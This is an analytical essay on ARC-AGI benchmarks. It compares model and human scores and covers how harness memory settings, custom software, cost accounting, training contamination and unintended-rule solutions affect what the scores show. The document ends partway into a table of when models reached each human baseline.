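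Conversely, a model can use fewer actions than people overall and still fall short of a perfect score. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5 with software that has the model write a small program to represent each game's rules, check it against past moves and use it to plan. On the public games, the system scored 99.2%. It finished all 25 games in fewer actions than the human reference and used 57% of the human total over the 183 levels, but only 19 games earned the maximum score. In the other six, the capped bonus for levels finished in fewer actions than the reference must have been too small to offset the points lost on levels that took more.

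ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a second system, Tycho, at 100.0% on the same public games. We can't tell from the 0.8-point difference between the two scores which system used fewer actions. We also can't fairly compare the 57% with Astra's result, because Zeng and colleagues compared total actions on the public games, which gave long levels more weight, while the foundation averaged the savings on each level of the hidden games.

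Something similar happens well below the top of the scale. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) describes a system, built on a freely available model, that completed 143 of the 183 public levels. Its median action count was 0.77 times the human reference, so it must have reached the cap on at least half of the levels it completed. The run still scored only 59.4%. Using fewer actions on those levels could not have raised the score, and most of the remaining credit was in the 40 levels the system failed to finish. For a model like this, RHAE largely measures how many levels it can complete.

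Without the cap, a single level could dominate a game's score, which is the problem the cap was meant to solve. If a model found a loophole that finished a 20-action level in two actions, the squared ratio for that level would be 100. A median of the action ratios, like the one Banwait reports, avoids this because one extreme level barely changes it.

The foundation could also compare models with a harder reference than the median. *ARC-AGI-3* describes two. The first takes, for each level, the fewest actions any tester needed on a first run. The second estimates the fewest actions that someone who already knew the rules would need to finish the level. The difference between them is roughly the number of actions that even the best newcomers use to find out what to do.

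*Witness* reports scores for its own puzzles against the theoretical minimum number of actions. Such a score would separate a model that uses half the median number of actions from one that matches the median, but its maximum would be harder to interpret. A newcomer has to use some actions to learn the rules, so a model could reach 100% on an unfamiliar game only by guessing correctly from the start, and nobody knows how far below 100% the best possible learner would score.

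## Whether people and models sit the same test

People in the San Francisco study could use everything they had worked out earlier in a game, but models in the original ARC-AGI-3 test lost their private reasoning after every action. A gap in scores may therefore come from this difference in conditions instead of from ability.

Memory is one of several conditions that a fair comparison has to hold equal, or give a reason for leaving unequal. These are the main ones for ARC-AGI-3:

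| Condition | People in the study | Models in official tests | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | None about the games | A short prompt, nothing about the rules | Neither side much |
| Form of input | Coloured picture | Grid written out as text | People, probably |
| Memory | Their own | Depends on the harness | People, in the standard harness |
| Tools | None, not even a scratch pad | None supplied, but models can keep written notes | Models, slightly |
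| Time | About 20 minutes a game | No limit on reasoning, but a limit on actions | Models |
| Attempts | One per game | One score per setting, with the best often quoted | Models, slightly |
| Practice | New games, about nine in a session | New games, but perhaps similar ones in training | Unclear |
| Cost | About $13 a game, before bonuses | $315 to $905 a game for GPT-6 Astra | Models |

People and models receive nearly equal instructions. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the model's prompt reads, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The model is also told that the game will carry out the last action in its reply and that the whole reply will carry over to the next turn. It is not told that fewer actions earn a higher score, and people received no reward for using fewer actions.

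The input format probably helps people, who can see at a glance that a block of cells is one object or that something has moved. A model has to work this out from thousands of characters, although text gives it exact positions, which are useful for counting and lining things up. The foundation argues that the format is not what held models back, citing a team at Duke University whose software raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game, with the grids still in text. That result shows only that the format doesn't make a game impossible; the format could still make play slower or more prone to error.

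People in the human study had nothing to write on but could keep their train of thought, whereas the standard harness let a model write things down but did not preserve its train of thought. The foundation also can't be sure that a commercial model uses no tools, because the company could run them unseen on its own servers.

The rules for failed attempts favor people. The ARC Prize Foundation excluded sessions in which participants rushed through games with little effort, and it counted a play as an attempt only if it lasted more than 30 actions. When a model leaves out outputs, the foundation marks the missing tasks as incorrect. Excluding human plays makes little difference to the reference counts in ARC-AGI-3, which come only from people who finished, but it would raise an average of human scores.

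Practice could favour either people or models. By the ninth game of a session, a participant knew what sort of game to expect, whereas the standard harness keeps a model's notes for only one game. But the model's developer may have trained it on similar games.

### How the original harness handled memory

A language model retains nothing between requests on its own, so for each move it can use only the text the harness sends it. The model reasons privately and then writes a reply containing an action, which the harness passes to the game.

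In July 2026, OpenAI examined how its model GPT-5.6 Sol had played and found that the harness was removing information in two ways. First, it discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. The model still had its past moves and the brief accompanying notes, but not the plans or inferences behind those moves. Second, the harness dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters.

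Under that limit, the conversation could hold only about 42 grids, even at one character per cell, because a grid has 4,096 cells. The human reference for the 15 public games reissued in April averages nearly 700 actions a game. A model that played as efficiently as the reference would have had about a sixteenth of a typical game in the conversation by the end. Much of what it lost would have come from levels it had already finished, but later levels build on what a player learned in earlier ones.

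Suppose that on move 10 a model presses a key, sees a shape turn, and infers that the key turns whichever shape is closest to the player. On move 11 it still has the grids and a note that it pressed the key, but it has lost the inference and has to make it again. About 40 moves later, it also loses the grids that showed the shape turning. The harness carried replies over, so the model could have saved the rule by writing it in a reply and copying it into later ones. But OpenAI trains its models to think privately before they reply, in conversations that keep the private thinking, so the models had little reason to repeat that thinking in their replies.

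The ARC Prize Foundation had already studied why models did badly. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, its researchers wrote out a winning strategy for each public game, then had AI coding tools compare the models' reasoning with that strategy to find where the models went wrong. OpenAI says this analysis prompted its own check. The method can locate a mistake, but it cannot show whether the model would still have made it if it could see its earlier reasoning.

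### OpenAI's test of two settings

OpenAI reran the public games with two settings changed. The model kept its private reasoning from move to move, and when the conversation grew too long, the software summarised the older part instead of deleting it, which OpenAI calls "compaction". GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3%, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as much text. It also reasoned less before each move, since it could build on its earlier conclusions.

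These scores are from the 25 public games. GPT-5.6 Sol's official 7.8% comes from the harder semi-private games, so comparing it with 38.3% mixes two sets of games. The settings account for the 25-point rise from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI gives one score for both changes together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

The same mix-up affects a comparison with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Days earlier, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) had reported a record official score of 30.2% for the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared OpenAI's 38.3% with that score, but Opus 5 had played the hidden games in the official harness. If the two settings had also tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the hidden games, it would have reached about 22%, still behind Opus 5. This is only a guess, because the ratio might differ on harder games and similar settings might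 also have raised Opus 5's score.

It is fairer to compare the model with people on the same 25 games, where OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%. By that estimate, the two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from just over a quarter of the average tester's to about four-fifths.

OpenAI had an interest in the result because it was testing its own product. But it used settings already in use in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, and the foundation soon found a larger effect in its own tests.

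### GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the 55 semi-private games with two harnesses. The standard harness lets any model carry forward the notes it chooses to write. The provider adapter keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using the developer's own features. The foundation ran each at six levels of reasoning effort:

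| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

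The two scores people usually quote, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. The adapter added 36 points at maximum effort, 45 at high effort, and more than 80 at low effort, where the gap was widest.

Memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning switched off than in the standard harness at maximum effort. With reasoning switched off, the adapter raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. There should be little private reasoning to keep in that setting, so most of the gain probably came from how the adapter handles a long history.

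Surprisingly, Astra did twice as well in the standard harness with no reasoning as with low reasoning effort. ARC Prize offers no explanation. A model without private reasoning may have to do its thinking in the reply, which the harness carries forward, while a model at low effort does some of its thinking privately and then loses it. Chance may also explain part of the difference, since the table has only one score for each combination.

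More reasoning generally did not make the runs more expensive, and with the adapter the cost fell at every step from no reasoning to maximum effort. This is presumably because a model that understands a game needs fewer moves, and each move requires another request. When both harnesses solved the same game at the same effort level, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens, the chunks of text that providers charge for. Across all games and effort levels, the adapter runs were about 3.7 times faster.

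#### Progress within one harness

Constantin also objects to the comparison that spread most widely after the launch, Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because only Astra had the adapter. In the standard harness, where Astra could not keep its private reasoning, it scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%. Assuming that the foundation did not change the harness in between, that is a rise of 55 points in under two months on the same hidden games, so the adapter cannot explain the whole improvement.

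By November, the leading models were close to 100% with an adapter, but they remained well apart without one. Faisal gives these standard-harness scores, with the rounded adapter scores alongside:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 points |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.0% | 29.7 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 points |

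The adapter figures match ARC Prize's *Results* table, which has a single ARC-AGI-3 column and does not list standard-harness scores separately. The 81.2%, 70.3% and 49.8% figures therefore come only from Faisal's news report.

If they are right, Gemini 4 Argon lost nearly three times as many points without the adapter as Claude Fable 5.2 did. The standard harness seems to measure something that models differ in, perhaps how well they choose and write notes. ARC Prize was struck by this skill in Astra. In one game, Astra condensed the positions of objects, the effect of each control and its next few moves into a few lines of code-like shorthand that it had made up itself.

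### The dispute over the standard harness

The foundation gave every model the same bare interface for two reasons. First, *ARC-AGI-3* argues that a future general system won't need help designed for a particular task, and it compares a model in the official test to a person walking into the testing centre for the first time. Second, if every company chose its own software, a higher score might reflect better software rather than a better model.

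OpenAI replied that no test measures a model in isolation, because somebody always has to choose the settings. Its models learn in training to build on their earlier reasoning, and its products preserve that reasoning. A test that removes it therefore measures the model under conditions few users will encounter. OpenAI recommended comparing models with the settings that products use.

OpenAI has a good case when models are being compared with people. Some software has to decide what the model sees on each turn, even under the foundation's original policy, which it described as using no harness at all. Deleting the model's private reasoning is as much a choice as keeping it. Human participants could remember their thoughts after each key press, and they would surely have done worse if they had had to rely on a few written notes instead. The analogy with a visitor to the testing centre therefore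 supports keeping the reasoning.

Using the same interface may also put some models at a disadvantage. According to The Decoder, part of the dispute was whether the foundation had tested OpenAI's models through an older type of connection that lacked features Anthropic's models already had. Even if it had not, a rule that deletes private reasoning puts a model at a greater disadvantage if it was trained to rely on that reasoning.

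The standard harness is easier to justify for comparing models with each other, because it puts every model under the same known restrictions and lets outsiders read the notes a model carries forward. With an adapter, even the foundation cannot see the retained reasoning. A general system should also be able to cope with an unfamiliar restriction, in this case by writing down what it will need. ARC Prize still holds that a future AGI should be able to solve the games this way. But a person can be intelligent without passing such a test, so a low score in the standard harness is weak evidence that a model reasons worse than people do.

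#### Chollet's line between settings and special software

Chollet accepted part of OpenAI's argument. According to The Decoder, he ruled out official scores from harnesses built to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that any customer can use and that the developer did not create for ARC-AGI-3. He granted that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable as long as the settings and the cost "are clearly reported".

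The Decoder took this as a concession that the official score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage. In September the foundation began to report both kinds of score, with labels. This was sensible, because the two harnesses measure different things. The adapter score is the better one to compare with a human score, since the adapter lets the model keep its reasoning, as people do. The conditions still aren't equal, because a model with an adapter can remember dozens of full grids exactly, which no person could do, and can reason for as long as its budget allows.

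Chollet's line may also move over time, because software that would count as special help one year may be an ordinary setting the next. *ARC-AGI-3* predicted that the best ideas from outside harnesses would end up inside commercial models, as had happened with step-by-step reasoning.

### Software written for the games

Custom harnesses can raise scores much further than the two settings did. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with their harness, compared with 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings. They left the model unchanged and added only software that has it write each game's rules as a program.

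Their result also depended on a second attempt. They first ran every game with the model at extra-high effort. If a game scored below 80, they ran it again at maximum effort and kept the higher score. Human participants had one attempt per game, so the 95.35% is not comparable with a human score, even leaving aside the software.

The foundation's main objection is that such gains may not transfer to new games. It hired researchers to build harnesses with access to only three public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set. The Duke harness, which let a model search its past moves with Python code, solved all three games in about as many actions as people took. The 97.1% on one unseen game came from this test, but on another, bp35, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The foundation concluded that the score partly measures the people who wrote the harness.

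The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the foundation suggests. A zero on bp35 with both setups shows that the software did not help on that game, but it does not show that the software had been fitted to the three known games. The 97.1% was also on a game that the researchers had not worked on. Searchable memory might be generally useful but insufficient for some games. The idea has held up well since. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox, who worked on the Duke software, and co-authors won the 2026 competition's paper prize for giving a model a complete, searchable record of what it had seen and done.

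ARC Prize observed something similar when it ran Astra in PRO-LONG, another harness with a protected space for running code. In a maze game with guards, Astra started with a program for finding paths, added one for combat and one for moving patrols, and used a fourth to check its predictions against the game. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because human participants could not run code. That seems right for comparing models with people, though the joint performance may be more useful for judging what AI can do in practice.

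Some software is hard to place on either side of Chollet's line. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a result from a toolkit that developers already use for ordinary products. The toolkit was not made for the games, so in that respect it resembles a general setting. But a company can adjust its prompts and tools until they work well on the public games. The hidden games would be the best check, but outside developers cannot run them. ARC Prize puts such scores on a separate community leaderboard, where entries must be general purpose and reproducible, but it does not verify most of them.

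Harnesses can also affect scores on grid puzzles, though not through memory. In December 2025, the start-up Poetiq reached 75% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks with GPT-5.2, about 15 points above the previous best, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). Poetiq adjusted the prompt and the code that directed the model's reasoning.

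### Dollars per game

Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. Astra's runs ranged from $315 to $905 a game. ARC Prize compares this cost with participants' pay, which was $12.78 per game attempted, excluding the $5 bonus for each game finished. On that basis, the 99.9% run cost nearly 27 times as much per game as a person.

That ratio overstates the model's relative cost, because Astra solved almost everything and people often did not. In the foundation's table of public games, participants finished 42% of their plays. At that rate, a finished game cost about $35 in fees and bonuses, which cuts the ratio to about ten. People probably finished fewer of the hidden games, so the true ratio is likely even lower. The claim that people can solve every game relies on about ten testers per game, who together cost at least $128.

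Even these ratios compare different things. A participant's fee covers 90 minutes of their time and travel to a testing centre, and would be about the same if the tasks were easy. A model's price covers computing equipment, electricity, staff and any profit the company makes. Neither includes the cost of preparation, such as a person's years of upbringing and education or a model's very expensive training run.

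ARC Prize tries to get round this by pricing the energy that a participant's brain uses. At 20 watts and 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 90-minute session costs 0.6 cents, or less than a tenth of a cent per game. Compared with $342, that makes the person about half a million times cheaper. But this compares the price of the person's energy with the retail price of Astra's runs. A like-for-like comparison would require knowing how much electricity those runs used, which we can't work out from the retail price.

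On the grid puzzles, human and AI costs were already close by the end of 2025. Poetiq's system cost under $8 per task. A typical participant in the San Diego study earned roughly $7.50 to $8.85 per test grid attempted, including bonuses.

The cheapest ARC-AGI-3 systems now cost less than people. Frieder ran his competition entry for nine hours on one graphics card. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, the run would cost $27, or about 50 cents a game for a set of 55. This excludes the cost of preparing the system, which included further training on records of its own play. The competition also allows software built specifically for the games.

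## Whether a high score shows general reasoning

GPT-6.2 scores 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, where the average participant solved about two-thirds of the tasks. Anyone who concludes from this that the model reasons about unfamiliar problems as well as people do is relying on an argument with three premises:

1. The test problems are new to the model.
2. A solver can get them right only by finding the rule that the designer intended.
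3. Skill at finding such rules carries over to other kinds of problem.
4. Therefore, a model that matches people's scores also matches their abstract reasoning.

If a premise is false, the conclusion may still be true, but the score is no longer good evidence for it.

### How new the puzzles are

The hidden puzzles are new in the narrowest sense. Chen's winning competition entry ran offline on the private set and scored 91.25%. It can't have memorised the answers, so a system can score above 90% without a leak.

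A model may score high because it trained on puzzles so similar to the hidden ones that it has little left to work out. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could bring this about. The developer asks a model to invent and solve more puzzles of the same kind, checks the solutions automatically, and trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. The improved model then invents and solves the next batch. To make automatic checking possible, the model can, for example, write a puzzle's rule as a short program that produces the correct grid when run.

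This loop can produce millions of puzzles. Even without inventing new rules, a developer could recolour a four-colour puzzle in 3,024 ways and rotate or mirror each result in eight ways, giving over 24,000 versions. Doing the same to all 1,000 public training tasks would give about 24 million puzzles, but still only about 1,000 rules. New rules are more useful because, with enough of them, almost any hidden puzzle will resemble one the model has already solved.

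A person who spent a year practising the pattern puzzles in IQ tests would have a similar advantage. They would still be reasoning during the test, but their score would overstate how well they handle unfamiliar problems.

ARC-AGI-2's design makes such preparation more effective. The foundation closely matched the public and hidden evaluation sets to make their scores comparable, so practice on puzzles like the public ones also helps with the hidden ones.

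#### Gemini and the colour codes

The foundation believes preparation of this kind has happened with both grid benchmarks. Its evidence comes from a test in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received grids of numbers and a prompt that mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours those numbers stand for in ARC. Picking two of the ten colours at random would get both right about once in 90 tries.

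The passage is strong evidence that Gemini's training data included ARC material and that the model recognised the format. It isn't evidence that the model had seen any hidden puzzles. It also doesn't show that Google trained the model on ARC deliberately, since the public puzzles have been online since 2019 and a model could learn the colour code from ordinary web pages. *ARC Prize 2025* acknowledges that the foundation cannot tell whether the exposure was accidental or intentional, or measure how much it helped.

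The colours are arbitrary, so knowing that 3 means green does not help a model solve a puzzle. The passage matters only as a clue to what else the model may have learned.

#### Swapping the digits for symbols

A simple experiment gives a better idea of the size of the effect. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) replaced the ten digits in the public evaluation tasks with symbols such as "?" and "&" and left the puzzles otherwise unchanged. They ran GPT-5.2 twice on each version.

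| Public evaluation set | Digits, two runs | Symbols, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2% and 80.8% | 63.2% and 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5% and 23.5% | 16.8% and 13.5% |

On ARC-AGI-1 the average score fell by 14 points, and even the better run with symbols scored 10 points lower than the worse run with digits. On ARC-AGI-2 the model lost about a third of its score. Beger and colleagues conclude that training on ARC tasks had overfitted the model to the usual digits.

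That is plausible, but training data also contains far more tables of numbers than tables of punctuation marks, so symbols might be harder even for a model that had not been trained on ARC. Testing GPT-5.2 on other problems written in both forms would help distinguish the two explanations. The model also kept more than four-fifths of its ARC-AGI-1 score, so most of its success did not depend on familiar digits. Beger and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and it covers only one model at one level of reasoning effort.

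### Games unlike the public ones

The foundation learned from the grid puzzles that hidden tests must differ from anything the public can practise on. It therefore designed ARC-AGI-3 so that the hidden games share few mechanics with the public ones. It also kept far more games hidden than it released, whereas most ARC-AGI-2 tasks were public.

*ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes two kinds of overfitting, in which a system does well on a test for reasons that don't apply elsewhere. In task-specific overfitting, a developer prepares a system for the exact games it will play. Keeping the games hidden prevents this unless they leak. In domain-specific overfitting, the developer prepares it for ARC-like games in general, perhaps by training it on thousands of imitations. Such imitations are less useful because the hidden games differ from the public ones, but the foundation can't check a company's training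 data for them.

Exposure to the games may raise scores, but the evidence is weak. Zeng and colleagues observe that models whose training data ended before the games came out scored at most 30% with the foundation's basic software. Later models could have read about the public games or seen recordings of people playing them, but they are also better at most things, so the dates alone don't show how much exposure helped.

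The premise that the tasks are new to the models therefore holds better for ARC-AGI-3 than for the grid puzzles, whose format the models have very likely practiced extensively.

### Right answers from the wrong rules

A solver can produce the right grid without finding the designer's rule. Exact-match scoring can't detect this, so in a study first posted in October 2025, Beger and colleagues asked models to state their rules as well as their answers.

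The study used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles in the ARC format designed to be easy for people. It has 30 puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as inside and outside, or same and different. The study tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each model had one attempt per puzzle and received the grids as text or as images, with or without the ability to run Python code. The human results came from an earlier study in which online participants saw the puzzles as images.

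| Solver | Text | Text, with code | Image | Image, with code | Correct answers resting on unintended or wrong rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% | about 19% |
| People | — | — | 73.0% | — | about 7% |

The models' scores are for medium reasoning effort, and the last column gives their results for text with code.

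In one puzzle, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects from the grid. One participant wrote almost exactly that. Gemini instead proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by each shape's colour number, and removing the first two. This rule fitted every example but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude looked for the least frequent numbers and chose the second smallest, which happened to be right.

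Two members of the team classified each rule as intended, unintended but consistent with the examples, or wrong. On a sample that four people classified independently, any two agreed about 85% of the time. The stated rules matched the models' own grids in over 90% of the cases the team checked, so the models had probably not made the rules up afterwards.

#### How far apart were o3 and people?

The gap between o3's 27% and the human 7% is uncertain because, for about 19% of people's correct answers, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those answers relied on unintended rules, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, but the true figure could easily be above 7%.

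Combining accuracy with the rule classifications shows that o3, with text and code, solved at most 55% of all the puzzles by an intended rule, while people solved between 54% and 68% that way. So people were probably ahead of o3 on this measure, although o3's accuracy was slightly higher.

People and models also saw the puzzles in different forms. People saw coloured squares rather than digits, so they couldn't sort them by colour number. Beger and colleagues accept that people might use some of the same shortcuts if they had to work from digits, but nobody has tested this. They regard an unintended rule as a sign that the solver missed the concept the puzzle was meant to test, rather than as a mistake.

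#### Applying the result to newer models

All three models were more than a year old by late 2026, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the rule analysis on current models. The image results are probably the most outdated. *VISTA* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, using the same software, scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games when it received the grids as text and 47.3% when it received them as images.

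A high score also limits how often a model can be relying on unintended rules, because such rules often fail on the test grid, as Gemini's did. GPT-6.2 fails 4.2% of the ARC-AGI-2 tasks. If unintended rules fail half the time, it could be using them on at most about 8% of the tasks, but if they fail only a tenth of the time, the limit is 42%. Beger and colleagues suggest that the original ARC puzzles may allow fewer shortcuts than ConceptARC. ARC-AGI-2 tasks may allow even fewer, because they involve several rules acting together.

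In ARC-AGI-3, a model that has misunderstood a game tends to get stuck or waste moves on later levels. Zeng and colleagues built software that has the model write the game's rules as a program, then checks that program against every past move, which gives more direct evidence. In one game about moving shapes and mirrors, Claude Opus 4.8's final program reproduced 99.6% of the recorded history. A program that predicts the game this well is much better evidence of understanding than a correct grid, whether or not the model thought of the rules as the designer did.

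### Tests by other makers

People who do well on abstract pattern tests tend to do well at other mental work, so psychologists have long used such tests to measure general reasoning. That correlation need not hold for a model, because its training differs from how people learn.

In early 2026, a high score did not seem to show general reasoning. For *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) created simplified versions of 100 popular games from Apple's App Store and the computer-game store Steam. An AI model wrote the code, and people played the games and asked for corrections. The researchers then recruited 106 online participants, who each played ten randomly chosen games for two minutes per game.

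The human reference for each game is the median score of everyone who played it. About 11 people played each game, similar to the number in the ARC-AGI-3 study, but the ARC-AGI-3 reference leaves out people who didn't finish the level.

Seven models played the same games. They couldn't react in real time, so the software paused the game every second while they chose their next actions. It also let them keep notes. The best model reached 8.5% of the human median, and the models took 12 to 18 times as long as people. They were weakest on games that required memory, planning or working out how the game behaved. GPT-5.2 was one of the seven, and GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 54.2% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, not far below the average person.

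The 8.5% is a geometric mean, so a few very low scores can reduce it a lot. Ying and colleagues set the human median to 100 on each game and counted any model score below 1 as 1. A model that matched the median on 65 games and scored 1 on the other 35 would have a geometric mean of only 20. The actual models made almost no progress on 30 to 40 games and typically scored 10 to 30 on the rest, still far below the human median.

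#### The same kinds of test, months later

Newer models have done much better. According to *VISTA*, GPT-5.6 Sol beat the human median on ten of the AI GameStore games when it used software that stores every past image for the model to look at again. With the same software, it also beat novice players across 34 browser games from another collection, GameWorld. Ten games are a small sample. They may be the ten that Ying and colleagues made public, which are about as difficult as the full set but which the model could have seen in training.

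This success depended on both the model and the software, since the same model did considerably worse with minimal software. DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules, is a cleaner test. Its games show the player short strings of letters, numbers and symbols, which look nothing like ARC grids. In one game, the player asks whether various strings obey a secret rule, then must classify new strings, losing a life for each mistake.

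Zeng and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on the 21 public DiG-bench games. With only basic software, it won 11 games at medium reasoning effort, 16 at high effort and 19 at maximum effort. With their rule-writing software, it won 19, 20 and 21 games at the same effort levels. The human reference is weak because it shows only that at least one person won each game on a first attempt. Still, winning 19 games without the rule-writing software suggests that the model's skill at finding hidden rules extends beyond coloured grids.

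On MazeBench, a much longer exploration game, Astra with the same rule-writing software matched the median of the 50 best human players, which is a far harder standard than the median of everyone who tried.

These results support the transfer premise for recent models, at least between similar tasks. But all the tests are games or puzzles, where the player can try something and quickly see the result.

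### Systems built for the contest

A system built to solve ARC puzzles may not transfer to other tasks at all. Frieder designed a system for the competition and reports that it scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard, about 20 points above the average person. For some submissions, he trained the model on records of the system's own runs using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to success.

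Much of the ingenuity in that result is Frieder's, because he devised the procedures the model follows, whereas people in the San Diego study had to find their own methods. But Frieder's system also contains a large general-purpose language model, so it is not entirely specialised.

Smaller systems show more clearly that a high score need not reflect general reasoning. *ARC Prize 2025* describes the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with 7 million parameters, about 25,000 times fewer than the model Frieder started from. It does not use language and works by repeatedly revising a proposed grid. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with about 60% for the average online participant, but this does not show that it has three-quarters of a person's general reasoning ability. The approach worked less well on the harder puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where the model scored only 8%, though a later small model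 has reached 35.69%.

Case and Danger extended their method beyond ARC, using the ideas behind their puzzle solver to rediscover known equations in physics, biology and business from sparse, noisy data. But they had to build a second version of the program to do it, so the researchers, rather than the program, adapted the method to the new problems.

A score of 90% alone doesn't show whether a system has a general ability or its designers found a good way to solve ARC puzzles. The case for general ability is stronger when the system is a general-purpose commercial model that the foundation tested without special software.

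### Mathematical proofs as a reply

Those who think that models do reason can point to their work on problems that weren't designed as tests. Faisal reports that ARC Prize itself cites two mathematical results from 2026. One is OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in the case where an outside force acts on the fluid. The other is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, by the mathematician Levent Alpöge working with Anthropic's Claude. ARC Prize says that such work draws on the abilities ARC-AGI-3 tests, including exploration, planning and memory.

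A model's proof of an open problem is a strong reply to the worry about contamination, because the model can't have learned the proof from its training data if no one had found it. A rule that merely happens to fit a few examples also can't pass for a proof.

The reply is weaker on how far the results extend to other kinds of work. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that current models reason reliably only in fields where they have plenty of background knowledge and can get exact feedback on their answers. Mathematics meets both conditions unusually well. An ARC game, by contrast, tests how quickly a player learns when almost no background knowledge applies. The Riemann proof was also joint work, so it doesn't show what Claude would have done alone.

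*ARC-AGI-3* also claims that human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge in this way. That seems too strong, since a person who had never studied mathematics could not prove the Riemann hypothesis either.

A low score, taken alone, can also badly understate a model's reasoning ability. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. The conjecture is that if a network stays connected when any one link is removed, some collection of loops uses every link exactly twice. The same model scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, partly because of the memory settings.

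In January 2026, *ARC Prize 2025* said that machines able to adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" belonged to science fiction. Proving a famous conjecture may not count as such an innovation, since mathematicians had already stated the problem. But the year's results in mathematics have made it much harder to distinguish with confidence between solving a hard problem and inventing something new.

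### The invention gap and ARC-AGI-4

ARC Prize does not claim that GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 shows artificial general intelligence (AGI). It said at launch that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI. In September it added that the games leave out much of what makes the real world difficult. They are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. They are also closed-ended, meaning that the player has to discover a goal the designer has already chosen, and the level ends when the player reaches it.

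Scientists and engineers often have to decide which problems are worth solving, and may not know what a solution would look like. According to Faisal, the foundation calls the lack of this ability the "invention gap". ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, is supposed to test for it. The foundation has also said it is considering how to evaluate recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.

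Tasks that test invention will be harder to score than grid puzzles or games. Exact matching works only when the designer knows the answer, and counting actions requires a fixed end point. If the new tasks are open-ended, the scoring rule will have to credit good solutions that the designers never thought of, without rewarding answers that are merely odd.

The human baseline will need rethinking too. The two-solver requirement works for puzzles that many people can solve in a few minutes, but far fewer people will invent something new in that time, and those who do may each invent something different.

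## How the choice of human line changes the record of progress

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. Its strongest version, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 54.2% on ARC-AGI-2, according to the newsletter article *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*. That was just above one critic's estimate of the average human score (53%), but below the average in ARC Prize's launch table (60%), the contest's prize target (85%) and the human panel (100%). A writer could therefore cite a published figure to report either that AI had overtaken people or that it was barely halfway to matching them.

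### When models reached each line

This table lists the first commercial model known to have reached each human line in ARC Prize's tests. It leaves out contest entries and systems that add outside software to a model.

| Line | Model and score | Date | Setup | Same tasks for people and model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ARC-AGI-1** | | | | |
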